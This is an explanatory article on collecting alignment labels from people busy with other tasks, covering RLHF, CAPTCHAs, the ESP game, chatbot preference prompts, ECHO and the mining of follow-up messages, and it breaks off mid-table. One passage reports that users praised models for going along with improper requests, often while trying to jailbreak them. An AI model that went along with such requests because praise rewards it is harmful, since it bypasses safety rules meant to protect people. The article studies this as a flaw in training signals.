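# Passive human labelling for aligning language models: annotation inside everyday tasks, label quality and consent

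## What passive labelling is and why alignment training wants it

Passive labelling means collecting training labels from people who are trying to do something else, such as log in to a website, play a game or get a chatbot's help with a letter. A label is a human judgement attached to a piece of data, such as that a picture shows a bus or that one answer is better than another. Developers of large language models, the systems behind chatbots, are interested in passive labelling because one stage of training relies on human judgements, which are slow and expensive to get from hired people.

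### From a judgement to a training signal

Developers first train a language model on a very large body of text to predict the next token (a word or part of a word), then fine-tune it on examples of good responses to instructions. This training doesn't settle which of two fluent answers people would prefer, and nobody knows how to write such a preference as a formula. But people can compare answers, and Lambert points out in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that telling a good answer from a bad one is far easier than writing a good one.

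Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) builds on these comparisons. Arzberger, Buijsman and colleagues divide it into three stages in *Nothing Comes Without Its World*. First, the developers collect several answers to the same prompt from the model and ask human annotators which they prefer. The records of these choices are called preference data. Next, the developers train a second model, the reward model, to give any answer a score meant to match the annotators' choices. Finally, they adjust the language model so that its answers score highly.

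The reward model is often a copy of the language model with an extra layer that puts out a single number, r. To connect these numbers with people's choices, developers commonly use the Bradley-Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons from 1952:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

If answer A scores 2 and answer B scores 1, the formula gives a probability of about 0.73 that a person prefers A. Scores of 12 and 11 would give the same probability, because the formula uses only the difference between the scores. A difference of 0 gives 0.5, and a difference of 3 gives about 0.95.

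Training uses the formula in reverse, to infer scores from recorded choices. For each comparison, the loss (the quantity that training reduces) is minus the logarithm of the probability that the formula gave to the annotator's choice. If the annotator chose A, the loss is 0.31, and training widens the gap between the scores a little. If the annotator chose B, the loss is 1.31, and training pushes the scores the other way, nearly three times as hard. After many thousands of comparisons, the reward model can score answers that no person has seen. However, the scores have no fixed zero, so they only rank answers against each other, and a preferred answer may still be wrong.

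In the last stage, the language model answers fresh prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and an algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. The developers subtract a penalty that grows as the model drifts from its starting point, because the reward model is accurate only on outputs similar to those it learned from, and because the language model could otherwise collapse onto a few high-scoring answers (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023, *Direct Preference Optimization*). The method in that paper, DPO, trains the language model directly on the preference pairs, without a separate reward model. *KTO* (Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues, 2024) also drops the pairs and trains on single outputs, each marked as desirable or undesirable. KTO suits everyday use better because a chatbot's user normally sees only one answer.

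Some of this labelling no longer needs people. A program can check the answer to a mathematics problem, and many teams use another AI model to compare responses. According to Lambert, outsiders do not know how the leading developers balance human and AI judgements. Human judgement is hardest to replace where no such check exists, as with the tone of a condolence letter.

### Effort and knowledge

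People often confuse how much effort a passive label takes with how much the person providing it knows about its use. The table places five cases on both scales, with the paid annotator for comparison. Its entries describe the usual situation, and individual products differ.

| Case | Effort the label asks | What the person usually knows |
|---|---|---|
| Paid annotator | High: reads the answers and applies written guidelines | That the judgement is data for a model |
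| Thumbs-up | One click | That the company receives a rating, but not what happens to it |
| CAPTCHA | A few seconds of compulsory work | That the puzzle tests for a human, often nothing more |
| Rephrased question | None beyond typing the question | That the chatbot receives the message, often not that it can count as a judgement |
| Recorded mouse path | None | Nothing, unless the site's owner explains it |

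The CAPTCHA and the mouse path show most clearly that effort and awareness can vary independently. A CAPTCHA, the puzzle that a website sets to keep automated programs out, takes real work, yet the people solving it may have no idea that anyone uses their answers. Mouse paths can be recorded without any work from the person, whose knowledge of the recording depends entirely on what somebody has told them. Chang, Gomez and colleagues (2026), in *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference*, recorded consenting crowdworkers' mouse and gaze positions about ten times a second while they read chatbot answers. A company could collect the same kind of data from people who know nothing about it by making the recording opt-out, which means it is permitted until the user turns it off.

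The thumbs-up is a borderline case of passive labelling. The user gives explicit feedback by clicking it, but the click interrupts some other activity and the user may not think of it as work on a model. Some applications use the choices they collect from users to train future models, while others use them only to compare existing ones, and users can't tell which from the button.

People can label data "without noticing" in three senses. They may not notice the act itself, as when they move the mouse while reading. They may notice the act but not know that anyone records it. Or they may know about the recording but not that it is used to train a model. For example, someone who rephrases a question to a chatbot notices doing so, and may know that the company stores conversations, but may not know that the rephrased question can be used to judge the first answer. Telling users "we store your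 chats" addresses only the second case.

Most of the idea is older than language models. Law and von Ahn's *Human Computation* used that term for systems that draw on the work of game players, paid workers and people solving CAPTCHAs. The survey *Crowdsourcing Systems on the World-Wide Web* separated explicit systems from implicit ones, in which people solve the owner's problem as a side effect. It used "piggyback" for systems that exploit traces people leave in some other service, such as search logs. A 2015 thesis, *Mountain Peak Detection in Online Social Media*, called much the same approach "passive crowdsourcing", meaning that it takes the results of people's past activity as they are instead of paying people to shape the data. The survey listed manual effort as a separate dimension, but none of its nine dimensions covers what the people involved know.

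### The case for labels from ordinary use

Developers and researchers give three reasons for wanting passive labels: cost, scale, and doubts about whether hired annotators stand for real users.

Lambert describes a contract of about $500,000 for preference data as small. It might run for six weeks, with weekly deliveries, and the buyer should expect to throw out a good part of the early batches. Preference data works best when people judged outputs from the current version of the model or a close relative (on-policy data), so a team that keeps improving its model has to keep buying more. Meta collected the preference data for Llama 2 in 14 stages.

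A deployed chatbot largely avoids the staleness, because its users react to the current version. Only companies with users have this advantage, and outside researchers mostly work with public logs of conversations with somebody else's model. Passive labels also take work after they are collected. In *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025) trained models on real conversations and found that they had to filter the data for quality to make good use of it.

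One argument for passive labelling is the amount of data that developers leave unused. In *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026) observe that running models for users now takes more computing power than training them, yet those conversations typically contribute nothing to the next model. They trained four small open models on about 14,000 logged conversations that contained no ratings or comparisons, only the users' next messages. All four improved by about one to eight percentage points on AlpacaEval 2.0, a standard test of how often a judge prefers a model's answers to a fixed competitor's.

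Such messages are common. Jin and colleagues had an AI model sort the user messages in WildChat, a public collection of more than a million conversations with ChatGPT. In 26.5% of the messages, users retried a request and added a correction, a clarification or some other feedback. Only 1.25% expressed praise or satisfaction. Deliberate ratings seem to be much scarcer. Chang and colleagues cite an estimate that 1–3% of users give a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, though this isn't directly comparable with the WildChat figures, which are shares of messages rather than users. Follow-up messages also accumulate as people use the model, whereas collecting more judgements from hired labellers requires a larger budget.

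The third and least settled reason is that annotators may not judge responses as users would. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025), a Meta study that trained on heart-emoji reactions, argues that RLHF assumes annotators following guidelines want what users want. It calls for a move from "human feedback" to "user feedback". Jin and colleagues add that annotators judge isolated requests in an unnatural setting, without the history or goals that a real user brings.

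Arzberger and colleagues make a related complaint that a small group of annotators, or the people who write their guidelines, decides what counts as a good answer for everyone. They and others call this the "tyranny of the crowd worker". The complaint is not an argument for passive labels, because their remedy is to ask people more, gathering information about the values and circumstances of both annotators and users, while passive collection involves asking them less. Passive collection also replaces one unrepresentative group with another, since a product's users do not represent the public and only some of them leave usable traces.

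Some evidence suggests that requests from real use are more varied than those in annotated datasets. Jin and colleagues sampled 500 requests from each of three datasets and measured how far apart they were in meaning, with higher scores indicating more variety. WildChat, which records real use, scored 0.865. HH-RLHF, an older annotated dataset from Anthropic, scored 0.751, while the newer HelpSteer2 scored 0.848, so a well-made annotated dataset can come close to real use in variety. The comparison doesn't test whether annotators and users would judge the answers alike, which is the point in dispute.

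Guidelines also tell annotators what "better" means. Passive labels come without such a definition, so the developer has to guess afterwards what people were judging. In *The Empty Signifier Problem*, Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues (2023) discuss the Stanford Human Preferences dataset, whose makers turned upvotes on the discussion site Reddit into preference data. The dataset's documentation equates upvotes with helpfulness. Kirk and colleagues object that nobody gave the voters that definition, and a Reddit user may upvote a comment because it is funny.

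The usefulness of a passive label therefore depends on how accurate the guess behind it is. Results so far are mixed. In the mouse and gaze study, reward models given only the text of two answers picked the one the reader preferred about 55% of the time, barely better than chance. Adding features from the reader's mouse and eye movements raised accuracy to 64%, so these signals carry some information about preference but are still far from a reliable label. The readers were paid crowdworkers who had to spend at least 90 seconds on each conversation, and accuracy may be higher or lower for people in a hurry.

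The dispute over written reactions is sharper. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) describes them in its subtitle as "noisy as a learning signal". A user may complain after wording a request badly, or after the model correctly refuses one. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, reply that the fault lies largely in how researchers measured the benefit. They had models revise flawed answers with and without the user's feedback. On 1,000 cases from real conversations, a large model fixed the problem the user had raised 89% of the time with the feedback and 70% without it. A small model did so 53% and 26% of the time. They then took the cases where only the revision made with feedback had fixed the problem, and asked a strong AI judge which revision was better. For the large model's revisions, the judge picked the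 one that had fixed the problem just 34% of the time. Earlier studies had relied on similar judges to decide whether feedback helped.

This is a good reply, but the figures for real conversations are less reliable than they look. Another AI model judged whether each problem was fixed, and on the real conversations it agreed only weakly with a human checker (a Cohen's kappa of 0.24, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). Agreement was strong, at 0.81, in a parallel experiment where the researchers planted errors in sound answers. There, feedback raised the large model's success rate from 86% to 96% and the small model's from 43% to 78%, but it came from an AI model that knew exactly where the error was, and real users' feedback is less precise. Before testing the real conversations, the researchers also excluded slightly more than half of the feedback they had found because it did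 not apply to everyone who might ask the same question, as when a user asks for a pasta recipe and then says it should be vegan.

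## Labelling tasks placed inside CAPTCHAs, games and chat windows

An embedded task is a labelling question placed inside another activity. It gets a direct answer, so the developer doesn't have to guess whether a user who rephrased a question was complaining. But the answer may be unreliable, because people who are trying to do something else have no guidelines and little reason to take care, and the developer usually doesn't know the right answer to check theirs against. The designers of CAPTCHAs and games found good methods for handling this problem in the 2000s, but these methods work less well when the question is which of two chatbot answers is better.

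### A known word beside an unknown one

reCAPTCHA used the effort of solving CAPTCHAs to transcribe old books and newspapers. Von Ahn, Maurer and colleagues described it in *reCAPTCHA*, a 2008 paper in the journal *Science*. Two optical character recognition (OCR) programs, which turn pictures of text into text, read each scanned page. If they disagreed about a word, or the word was not in an English dictionary, the system marked it as suspicious. It then paired the suspicious word with a control word, whose answer it already knew, distorted both and showed them in random order.

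A visitor had to type both words, but the system checked only the control word. If that answer was right, the visitor got through and the system recorded the other answer as a plausible guess. Visitors couldn't easily tell which word was the control, because both OCR programs had failed to read the control words too.

The system then combined guesses from different people. Each person's guess counted as one vote and each OCR program's reading as half a vote, and a spelling needed at least 2.5 votes to win. Two people could settle a word if one of the programs agreed with them, and about 68% of the words needed only two people. If the first three people agreed with each other but with neither program, their spelling also won, and the word became a control word for later visitors. If six people asked for a different pair before any spelling had won, the system dropped the word as unreadable.

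To measure reCAPTCHA's accuracy, the researchers had professionals transcribe 50 *New York Times* articles published between 1860 and 1970, 24,080 words in all. reCAPTCHA got 99.1% of the words right, while one of the OCR programs alone got 83.5%. The professionals' own transcripts originally contained 189 errors, nearly as many as reCAPTCHA's 216.

The 99.1% accuracy is for the whole transcription, though, and visitors never saw most of the words. The researchers estimated that about a quarter of the words in a book are suspicious. If the same share held for these articles and every error fell on a suspicious word, the error rate on those words would be about 3.6%, which is still very good for people who were only trying to open an email account.

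The extra work didn't slow visitors down. In a test with 1,000 people on each version, reCAPTCHA took 13.1 seconds on average and a conventional CAPTCHA took 13.5. Websites that switched to reCAPTCHA also tended to get fewer complaints. Von Ahn and colleagues attributed this partly to people being glad to help digitise books, which implies that at least some visitors knew what their typing was for.

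### Agreement between strangers

The ESP game, which von Ahn and Dabbish presented in *Labeling Images with a Computer Game* (2004), collected image labels without the stock of known answers that control questions need. It paired players at random over the internet and showed both the same picture. They couldn't communicate or see each other's guesses, and they scored when both had typed the same word. Their only instruction was to "think like each other". Since the picture was all they had in common, the easiest way to match was to type something about it, and the matching word became a label.

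Once a pair agreed on a word for a picture, it became a taboo word that later pairs could not use for that picture. This kept players from filling the database with words like "man". The designers could also require several pairs to agree before accepting a label, although the version they tested required only one. To prevent cheating, the game checked that partners had different IP addresses. If many players used the same trick, such as typing "a" for every picture, the average time to agreement would fall sharply, and the game could respond by pairing people with recordings of earlier players.

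Von Ahn and Dabbish asked at the start of their paper, "what if people labeled images without realizing they were doing so?" In four months, 13,630 people playing their ESP game produced almost 1.3 million labels. The researchers then asked 15 people who had not played to judge the first six labels on each of 20 pictures. On average, the judges said they would use 85% of the words to describe the picture to someone who couldn't see it, and they found 1.7% irrelevant. Google licensed the game in 2006 and ran its own version until September 2011, according to EduTech Wiki's *ESP game* (2013).

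The weakness of rewarding agreement is that it favours the word a stranger is most likely to type. Weber, Robertson and Vojnovic pointed out in *Rethinking the ESP Game* that players drift towards obvious labels, which a language model could often have predicted from the labels already on the picture. This does little harm when the obvious label is true, but it would matter more with preferences. If a game rewarded two people for choosing the same chatbot answer, they would learn to guess what other people like, and someone with an unusual preference would score better by hiding it.

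### Image CAPTCHAs and the use of their answers

Researchers soon moved reCAPTCHA's design from words to pictures. In *CAPTCHA-based Image Labeling on the Soylent Grid*, Faymonville, Wang and colleagues (2009) showed people two photographs of groceries, one with a known answer and one without. In one task people typed the word inside a marked box, and in another they drew a box around a given word. In a first trial with nine students, only 42% of typing attempts passed. This rose to 92% in a second trial, when the researchers ignored capitalization and allowed one wrong character, though by then the students were also more used to the system. A drawn box, unlike a word, has no exact right answer, so the researchers had to decide how much error to allow. They accepted corners that were a few pixels off, but only 49% of drawing attempts passed in each trial.

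Searles, Prapty and Tsudik report in *Understanding reCAPTCHAv2 via a Large-Scale Live User Study* that Google bought reCAPTCHA in 2009 and began replacing distorted text with Street View pictures in 2012. Google (2014) introduced the "I'm not a robot" checkbox in a blog post, explaining that most people would only have to tick it. The picture puzzle became a fallback for visitors the software could not confidently classify.

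Google was fairly open about how it used reCAPTCHA answers. A Skeptics Stack Exchange user (2016) quoted a Google page that listed "annotating images, and building machine learning datasets" among the uses. In *Are reCAPTCHA datasets public?*, Sobel (2017) quoted similar wording and asked whether outsiders could have the data. Neither quotation identifies the datasets or the products that used them.

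hCaptcha, a competitor, made labelling part of its business. It sells the work to companies that need labelled data and shares the income with the website, not with the visitor who solves the puzzle. In a post on its payments, hCaptcha (2019) described mixing a small share of questions with known answers among questions that customers want answered, then combining the responses of different visitors. Ordinary labelling platforms often accept only workers who have completed 50 to 100 tasks with at least 95% accuracy. hCaptcha may get just three or nine answers from a visitor it has never seen before, so it has to extract something from people who are right 90% of the time or a little less.

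A given CAPTCHA answer may not end up as a label today. hCaptcha has to keep bots out even when no customer is paying for labels, and its *Working as an individual data labeler* warns that paid questions may not always be available. Vice's *Captcha Is Asking Users to Identify Objects That Don’t Exist* reports that in 2023 people logging in to the chat service Discord had to pick out a "Yoko", an apparently AI-generated cross between a snail and a yo-yo. Whoever generated the picture presumably knew what they had asked for, so a visitor's answer would add little. Simple labels are also less valuable now that programs can recognise many images themselves. Searles and colleagues report that published attacks solve 85% of reCAPTCHA's picture puzzles and 96% of hCaptcha's.

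Google changed its terms in April 2026 and, according to Google Cloud's *Frequently Asked Questions*, now commits to using customer data from reCAPTCHA only to run the service and keep its security effective. On a plain reading, this rules out training an unrelated image model, but the page doesn't mention answers to picture puzzles, so they may not count as customer data. hCaptcha still sells labelling, and its *Cost-effective data labeling at scale* offers customers millions of labelling tasks a day. A visitor asked to pick out traffic lights can't tell whether the answers will train a model, calibrate the system or only give access to the page.

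### Asking for a preference in a chat window

Chatbots made it possible to collect the comparisons used in RLHF during ordinary conversations. ChatGPT, for example, sometimes shows two answers to the same message and asks which one the user prefers. The user's choice provides the same kind of preference data as a paid annotator's, but it comes from the person who wanted the answer. The developer has to generate a second answer, and the user has to read it, though users can choose without doing so.

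Chatbot Arena, a public website that researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, opened in 2023, makes comparing models' answers its main activity. A visitor types any prompt and gets answers from two unnamed models. The site reveals the names only after the visitor votes for one or declares a tie, which stops people from voting for a brand. It converts the votes into a ranking of models with the same Bradley-Terry formula that reward models use. The site is a borderline case of passive labelling because visitors know they are voting but may come mainly for free access to good models.

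Other companies, such as Rapidata, let mobile app users answer a short labelling question instead of watching an advertisement. This reaches people who would never sign up as annotators. But like paid annotators, they are judging an answer to somebody else's question, and they want to get back to their app.

ECHO, a system from late 2025, asked people about their own messages. In *Authors Should Annotate*, Ma, Johnson and colleagues (2025) worked with echo LLM, a free chatbot that shows users product recommendations. Three of the six researchers are affiliated with the company. They argued that only the writer of a message really knows what it meant. An outside annotator who reads "want to switch to a new health insurance provider to cover dental" has to guess how urgent the matter is.

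ECHO works in a loop:

1. Small language models read the user's message and each guess one thing about it, such as the user's mood or how soon they want to buy.
2. Another model, the selector, scores how useful each guess is for choosing a product and how uncertain it is.
3. If enough of the guesses need checking, a pop-up asks the user four short questions, with the system's own guess among the options. The user can't answer in the first five seconds, which is meant to encourage reading.
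4. The answer corrects the model that made the guess and updates the selector's estimate of uncertainty.
5. Clicks on the resulting advertisements teach the selector which guesses are useful. They don't change the guessing models, because an ignored advertisement doesn't reveal whether the guess was wrong or just irrelevant.

Users were paid $0.08 per answer and could decline without any effect on the service. They completed 84% of about 55,000 pop-ups, which yielded 185,548 labels in two months. The money also attracted people who sent messages only to trigger questions. Their answers were not passive labels, because they had come to do the labelling, and the researchers filtered out many of these users.

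The main result concerns advertising. Over about four weeks, users clicked on 7.52% of the recommendations that ECHO chose. (The reported counts, 789 clicks on 10,378 displays, give 7.60%.) For eight of those days, the chatbot also showed banners from an established advertising company, and users clicked on 1.40% of them. That is only 24 clicks on 1,711 displays, but the fivefold gap is too large to be due to chance.

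The click comparison is weak evidence that the labels were accurate, because the two sets of advertisements differed in much else. A language model wrote ECHO's recommendations to fit the conversation, while the other company matched banners to keywords, and the two drew on different products. To isolate the effect of the labels, the researchers would have needed to run ECHO with and without them, or with the answers shuffled between users. Even then, a click would show at most that the advertisement was appealing. People also click by accident or out of curiosity, and a wrong guess about someone's mood can still lead to a product they like.

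In a separate, more direct test of the labels, the researchers asked other annotators to read the conversations and predict users' answers to 1,962 four-option multiple-choice questions about how they felt. Workers on Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, matched the user's answer 33% of the time, compared with 25% expected from random guessing. Language models and hand-picked annotators, whom the researchers call experts, both matched it about 42–43% of the time, though the experts saw only 300 of the questions.

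These figures show that outsiders disagree with users, but not that the users are right. To test this, Ma and colleagues gave language models five of a user's other questions with answers attached, and asked them to predict the user's answer to a sixth. Depending on the model, the predictions were right 43–47% of the time with the user's own answers attached and 40–44% with the experts'. The gap is modest, and the test favours the users because it uses their answers to predict their answers. A user who always clicked the first option would look very consistent even if those answers were wrong.

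### Voting and hidden checks in numbers

All these systems rest on a little probability. Suppose a question has two possible answers, and three people, each right 80% of the time, answer independently. The majority is right if all three are right, or if exactly two are:

0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 0.512 + 0.384 = 0.896

If each labeller is right 80% of the time, a majority vote of three is right 89.6% of the time, a vote of five 94.2%, and a vote of eleven 98.8%. The gain depends on each labeller being more accurate than chance. At 60% accuracy, three votes reach only 64.8%, and at 50%, extra votes add nothing.

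Known-answer checks screen for guessing. Someone clicking at random passes one two-choice check half the time and five in a row about 3% of the time ((1/2)⁵). reCAPTCHA could rely on a single check because it had more than 100,000 control words, so a program guessing among them had about one chance in 100,000 of passing.

Strict checks also reject some careful people. A person who gets each check right 95% of the time has only a 77% chance of passing all five checks. Allowing one mistake raises that to 98%, but lets through 19% of people who click at random.

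A system can also weight votes instead of rejecting people. If it knows that a person is right with probability p, and errors are independent, the best weight for that person's vote on a two-way question is ln(p / (1 − p)). A person who is right 90% of the time gets a weight of 2.2, one who is right 60% of the time gets 0.4, and one who is right half the time gets zero. hCaptcha has not published its formula, but its post also treats a visitor who is right half the time as having no value. Three answers are too few to estimate p well, however.

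### Where the checks fail for preferences

All of this assumes that each question has a right answer. "Which word is in the picture?" has one, even if nobody has written it down yet. There may be no right answer to which of two competent condolence letters is better, so a developer can't use that comparison as a control question, and calling a labeller "80% accurate" on such comparisons has no clear meaning.

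Some comparisons do have a better answer, for instance when one response contains a factual error. Voting still helps less than it would if labellers erred independently, because people make the same mistakes. Suppose labellers are right 80% of the time overall, but on a tenth of the pairs a confident, well-written falsehood fools everyone. Each person is then right eight times out of nine on the other pairs. The majority of three votes is right 86.9% of the time, compared with 89.6% if errors were independent, and adding more votes cannot raise accuracy above 90%.

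Language models often made the same errors in the ECHO data. Three models labelled every question, and each matched the user's answer about 42–43% of the time. If they had erred independently, spreading their mistakes evenly over the three wrong options, all three would have agreed on about 10% of the questions, and the shared answer would have matched the user's about 78% of the time. Instead, they agreed on 38% of the questions and matched the user on only half of those. Some wrong options were probably more tempting than others, which leads labellers to make the same mistakes. Human experts did better, matching the user 63% of the time when all three agreed, though that figure is based on only 46 questions.

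Differences in values are a separate problem because the minority isn't making a mistake. Suppose 60% of users prefer brief answers and 40% prefer detailed ones. A majority vote of three random users picks the brief answer 64.8% of the time, and a vote of 101 picks it about 98% of the time. Adding votes removed errors from reCAPTCHA's transcripts, but here it makes the label less likely to reflect what the 40% prefer.

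The loss carries over into the reward model. If the developer trains on the individual votes, the Bradley-Terry formula puts the brief answer about 0.4 points ahead, which corresponds to a 60% chance that a person prefers it. If the developer trains on the verdicts of 101-person votes, the gap grows to about 3.9 points, which would mean that hardly anyone wanted detail. Training on the individual votes avoids this exaggeration, but the reward model still gives each answer one score for all users, and the brief answer still scores higher. To serve the 40% who prefer detail, the developer has to know which users they are.

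A developer can still check whether people are paying attention by planting pairs in which one answer is plainly worse, for example because it answers a different question or breaks off mid-sentence. Anyone who has read both answers should choose correctly, whatever their taste. Passing shows only that the person was paying attention. If the developer planted subtler pairs, such as a blunt answer and a gentle one, the check would unintentionally filter people by their preferences.

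Planted pairs are awkward to use in a chatbot. A user who sees one comparison a month would need five months to complete five checks, and each check would show them a bad answer when they wanted a good one. It is more practical to show a few planted pairs to many users and estimate what share of them are guessing. If 90% of users pass, and everyone who isn't guessing passes, then about 20% are guessing, since half of the guessers pass by luck. The developer can then correct the totals, because with 20% guessing, a true 60/40 split appears as 58/42. This correction assumes that users are as careless on real comparisons as on planted ones, and it can't identify which votes were guesses.

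Another check, which requires no extra work from the user, is to measure how often people choose the left-hand answer. If the software places the two answers at random, the left one should win about half the time over many comparisons. A share of 55% would mean that position is deciding some of the choices. Random placement keeps this bias from favouring either model in the totals, but the affected votes still add noise.

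## Labels read from what users write next

Users also judge answers without being asked. Someone who replies "no, I meant the 2019 figures" shows that the last answer was wrong and what was wrong with it, even though they only wanted the right figures. To use such replies as labels, a developer has to find them among ordinary messages, work out what they imply about the previous answer, and turn that into a training signal.

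### Five kinds of feedback

Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2024), in *Naturally Occurring Feedback is Common, Extractable and Useful*, divided these replies into one positive and four negative categories. One author read the first 300 multi-turn conversations in LMSYS-Chat-1M, a public collection from Chatbot Arena, and excluded any that were offensive or not in English. Of the remaining 223 conversations, 77 contained feedback, with 101 cases in total.

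| Category | What the user does | Typical wording | Cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rephrasing | Repeats the request or puts it another way | "Actually, I wanted..." | 37 |
| Asking for clarification | Asks for something the answer should have included | "Are you sure?" | 24 |
| Error with correction | Says the answer is wrong and how to fix it | "No, I wanted..." | 18 |
| Error without correction | Says only that the answer is wrong | "That's incorrect" | 13 |
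| Praise | Thanks the model or confirms the answer | "Thank you!" | 9 |

Some of the categories differ only slightly, as the wording for rephrasing and for an error with correction shows. When a second person relabelled part of the sample, the two labellers agreed fairly well on which messages contained feedback (a kappa of 0.65). Where both saw feedback, they chose the same category 79% of the time.

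In an invented conversation, a landlord sends a chatbot four messages. The landlord first asks for a text telling tenants that a plumber is coming on Thursday. This message gives no label, because there is no earlier answer to judge. The chatbot writes three formal paragraphs, and the landlord asks again for "a text message, two sentences". This is rephrasing, so the first answer gets a negative label. The second answer is short but says Tuesday, and the landlord replies "Thursday, not Tuesday". This falls under error with correction, so the second answer also gets a negative label. The third answer is right, and the landlord writes "Great, now put it in Polish". This counts as praise, so the third answer gets a positive label. The chatbot translates the message and the landlord leaves without replying, so the translation gets no label, however good or bad it is.

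The three labels leave out much of what the landlord wrote. The second answer had only one wrong word, but its label applies to the whole answer. The landlord also gave the right word, which a plain negative label does not record.

Don-Yehiya and colleagues gave the five definitions to an open language model, Mixtral, to label conversations in bulk. The annotator had found 101 pieces of feedback in the hand-labelled conversations. Mixtral flagged 134, of which 58 matched the annotator's. It missed over 40% of the feedback the annotator found, and more than half of what it flagged was wrong by the annotator's standard, although many of those cases were debatable. It extracted about 174,000 examples from the whole collection, with roughly 15 negative ones for every positive one.

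The researchers then fine-tuned a small model on 8,448 answers that had drawn praise. GPT-4 judged the new model's answers better than the original's in 78% of comparisons. However, the original had no chat training, and a copy fine-tuned on randomly chosen conversations beat the original in 75% of comparisons, so most of the gain came from training on any conversations and the praise added little.

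### How reliable the labels are

Liu, Zhang and Choi examined the same categories more closely in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*. They labelled every user message after the first in 109 conversations, 75 from LMSYS and 34 from WildChat, whose users got free access to GPT models in exchange for sharing their conversations. In later turns, more than half of the user messages contained feedback, and praise was rare. Two of the researchers labelled the same conversations, about half of the total. Their kappa was 0.70 for whether a message contained feedback and 0.60 for the exact category, so they disagreed on a fair number of messages even with written definitions.

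Automatic detection was much less accurate. The researchers gave GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, the definitions and several worked examples. On three-turn excerpts, it was right 81% of the time about whether the last message contained feedback. When it had to label every message in a full conversation, its accuracy fell to 42%. It found only 36% of the feedback, and 61% of the messages it flagged contained some. These figures are rough, because the reported accuracy for sorting the same conversations into three categories instead of two is higher, at 55%, which is impossible if both scores count the same predictions.

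Estimates of how common feedback is also vary widely, even for the same logs. Jin and colleagues counted any retry that added information, and so classed 83% of WildChat messages after the fifth turn as feedback. Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *WildReward*, looked for explicit reactions in 10,000 follow-up messages from any stage of WildChat conversations and classed 17% as negative, 1% as positive and 82% as neutral.

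The rare praise is also hard to trust. Liu and colleagues scored 6,000 user messages with an automatic toxicity detector. In both collections, the requests that led to praise were slightly more toxic than randomly chosen ones. The researchers then read through them and found that users tended to praise the model for going along with improper requests. In LMSYS, many of these users were trying to jailbreak the model (talk it out of its safety rules) and praised it to keep it going. The difference in toxicity was small, so plenty of praise is probably sincere, but a developer who rewards every praised answer will also reward some that went along with improper requests.

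Complaints cause the opposite problem when a model correctly refuses a request. Peng and colleagues trained reward models on about 186,000 labelled answers from WildChat, after using another AI model to find and correct for 572 unjustified complaints about refusals, only 0.3% of the data. When a request was harmful, the smaller reward model correctly preferred a refusal 90.4% of the time with this step and 28.5% without it. But the step also made the model less likely to prefer a helpful answer when the request was harmless, from 97% of the time to 72%.

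Liu and colleagues also tested whether the content of a complaint is useful for training. They collected 20,000 conversations in which the detector had found negative feedback and had GPT-4o-mini use the complaint to rewrite each disliked answer. They then fine-tuned two older open models, Vicuna-7B and Mistral-7B, on the rewrites. GPT-4o-mini was stronger than either model, so training on almost any of its answers would probably have helped. For comparison, the researchers trained other copies of the two models on GPT-4o-mini's answers to randomly chosen requests, written without any feedback.

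Across both models and both sets of logs, the rewrites beat the answers to random requests in three of four comparisons on MT-Bench, which consists of 80 fairly short two-part questions. They lost all four on WildBench, which uses long and detailed requests from real users. With WildChat data, the rewrites raised Vicuna's MT-Bench score from 6.09 to 6.86, while the answers to random requests raised it only to 6.19. On WildBench, the rewrites lowered Vicuna's score from 26.0 to 23.4, while the answers to random requests raised it to 28.7. The rewrites improved Mistral's WildBench score, but the answers to random requests improved it more.

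One explanation Liu and colleagues offer is that users already spell out what they want in WildBench requests, so a model that has learned to guess at unspoken wishes follows those requests less closely. The training data may well teach such guessing, because a rewrite responds to both the request and the complaint, but the model learns to produce it from the request alone. If a user asks for a summary and later asks for bullet points, the model learns to use bullet points when nobody has mentioned them. A comparison on LMSYS requests fits this explanation. A reward model that could see the complaint scored the rewrite higher than an answer written without the complaint 48% of the time. When the reward model saw only the original request, this fell to 19%.

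### A signal for each word

The method in Kleine Buening and colleagues' paper, called SDPO, needs neither a detector nor a rewrite. It relies on the fact that a model can often see what was wrong with an answer once it has read the user's reply. It works as follows:

1. Take a conversation, the answer that came next and the user's reply to that answer.
2. Compute how probable the model finds each token of the answer, given the conversation and the answer's earlier tokens.
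3. Add the user's reply to the prompt, introduced as a future message that should guide the answer, and compute the probabilities of the same tokens again. The model doesn't write anything new.
4. For each token, subtract the logarithm of the first probability from the logarithm of the second.
5. Train the model, without the reply in its prompt, to make tokens with a positive difference more likely and tokens with a negative difference less likely.

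As a formula:

signal for a token = ln P(token | conversation, reply, earlier tokens) − ln P(token | conversation, earlier tokens)

In one of the paper's examples, the user asks whether water is wet and wants only YES or NO. The model answers "YES, water is wet", and the user complains that they had asked for only YES or NO. Suppose the model gave the comma after YES a probability of 0.60, which falls to 0.06 once the complaint is added to the context. The signal for the comma is ln(0.06/0.60), or about −2.3. If the probability of YES rises from 0.90 to 0.95, its signal is only about +0.05. Training therefore sharply lowers the probability of the comma and barely changes that of YES, whereas a thumbs-down would count against the whole answer.

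If the chatbot drafts an email and the user then asks an unrelated question, such as "What is 27*4?", each word of the email is about as probable with the question in the model's context as without it. The ratio of the two probabilities is close to 1 and its logarithm is close to 0, so the draft has almost no effect on training. The researchers sometimes saw a weak positive signal after a change of subject, which amounts to treating the change as mild approval. That will be wrong when the user has given up.

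Kleine Buening and colleagues also prove that the method maximises the user's hidden reward, under assumptions they call idealised. One is that the model updates on the reply by Bayes' rule, and so favours answers that make the reply likely. If it did exactly that, complaints would reinforce bad answers, because "I said YES or NO only" is most likely to follow an answer that broke the rule. The researchers instead prompt the model to use the reply as guidance, which probably explains why complaints improve its answers. The test results are therefore better evidence for the method than the proof is.

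The 14,000 training conversations supplied about 50,000 answers with replies. One of the four models, Qwen3-8B, improved on all five tests:

| Test | Before | After |
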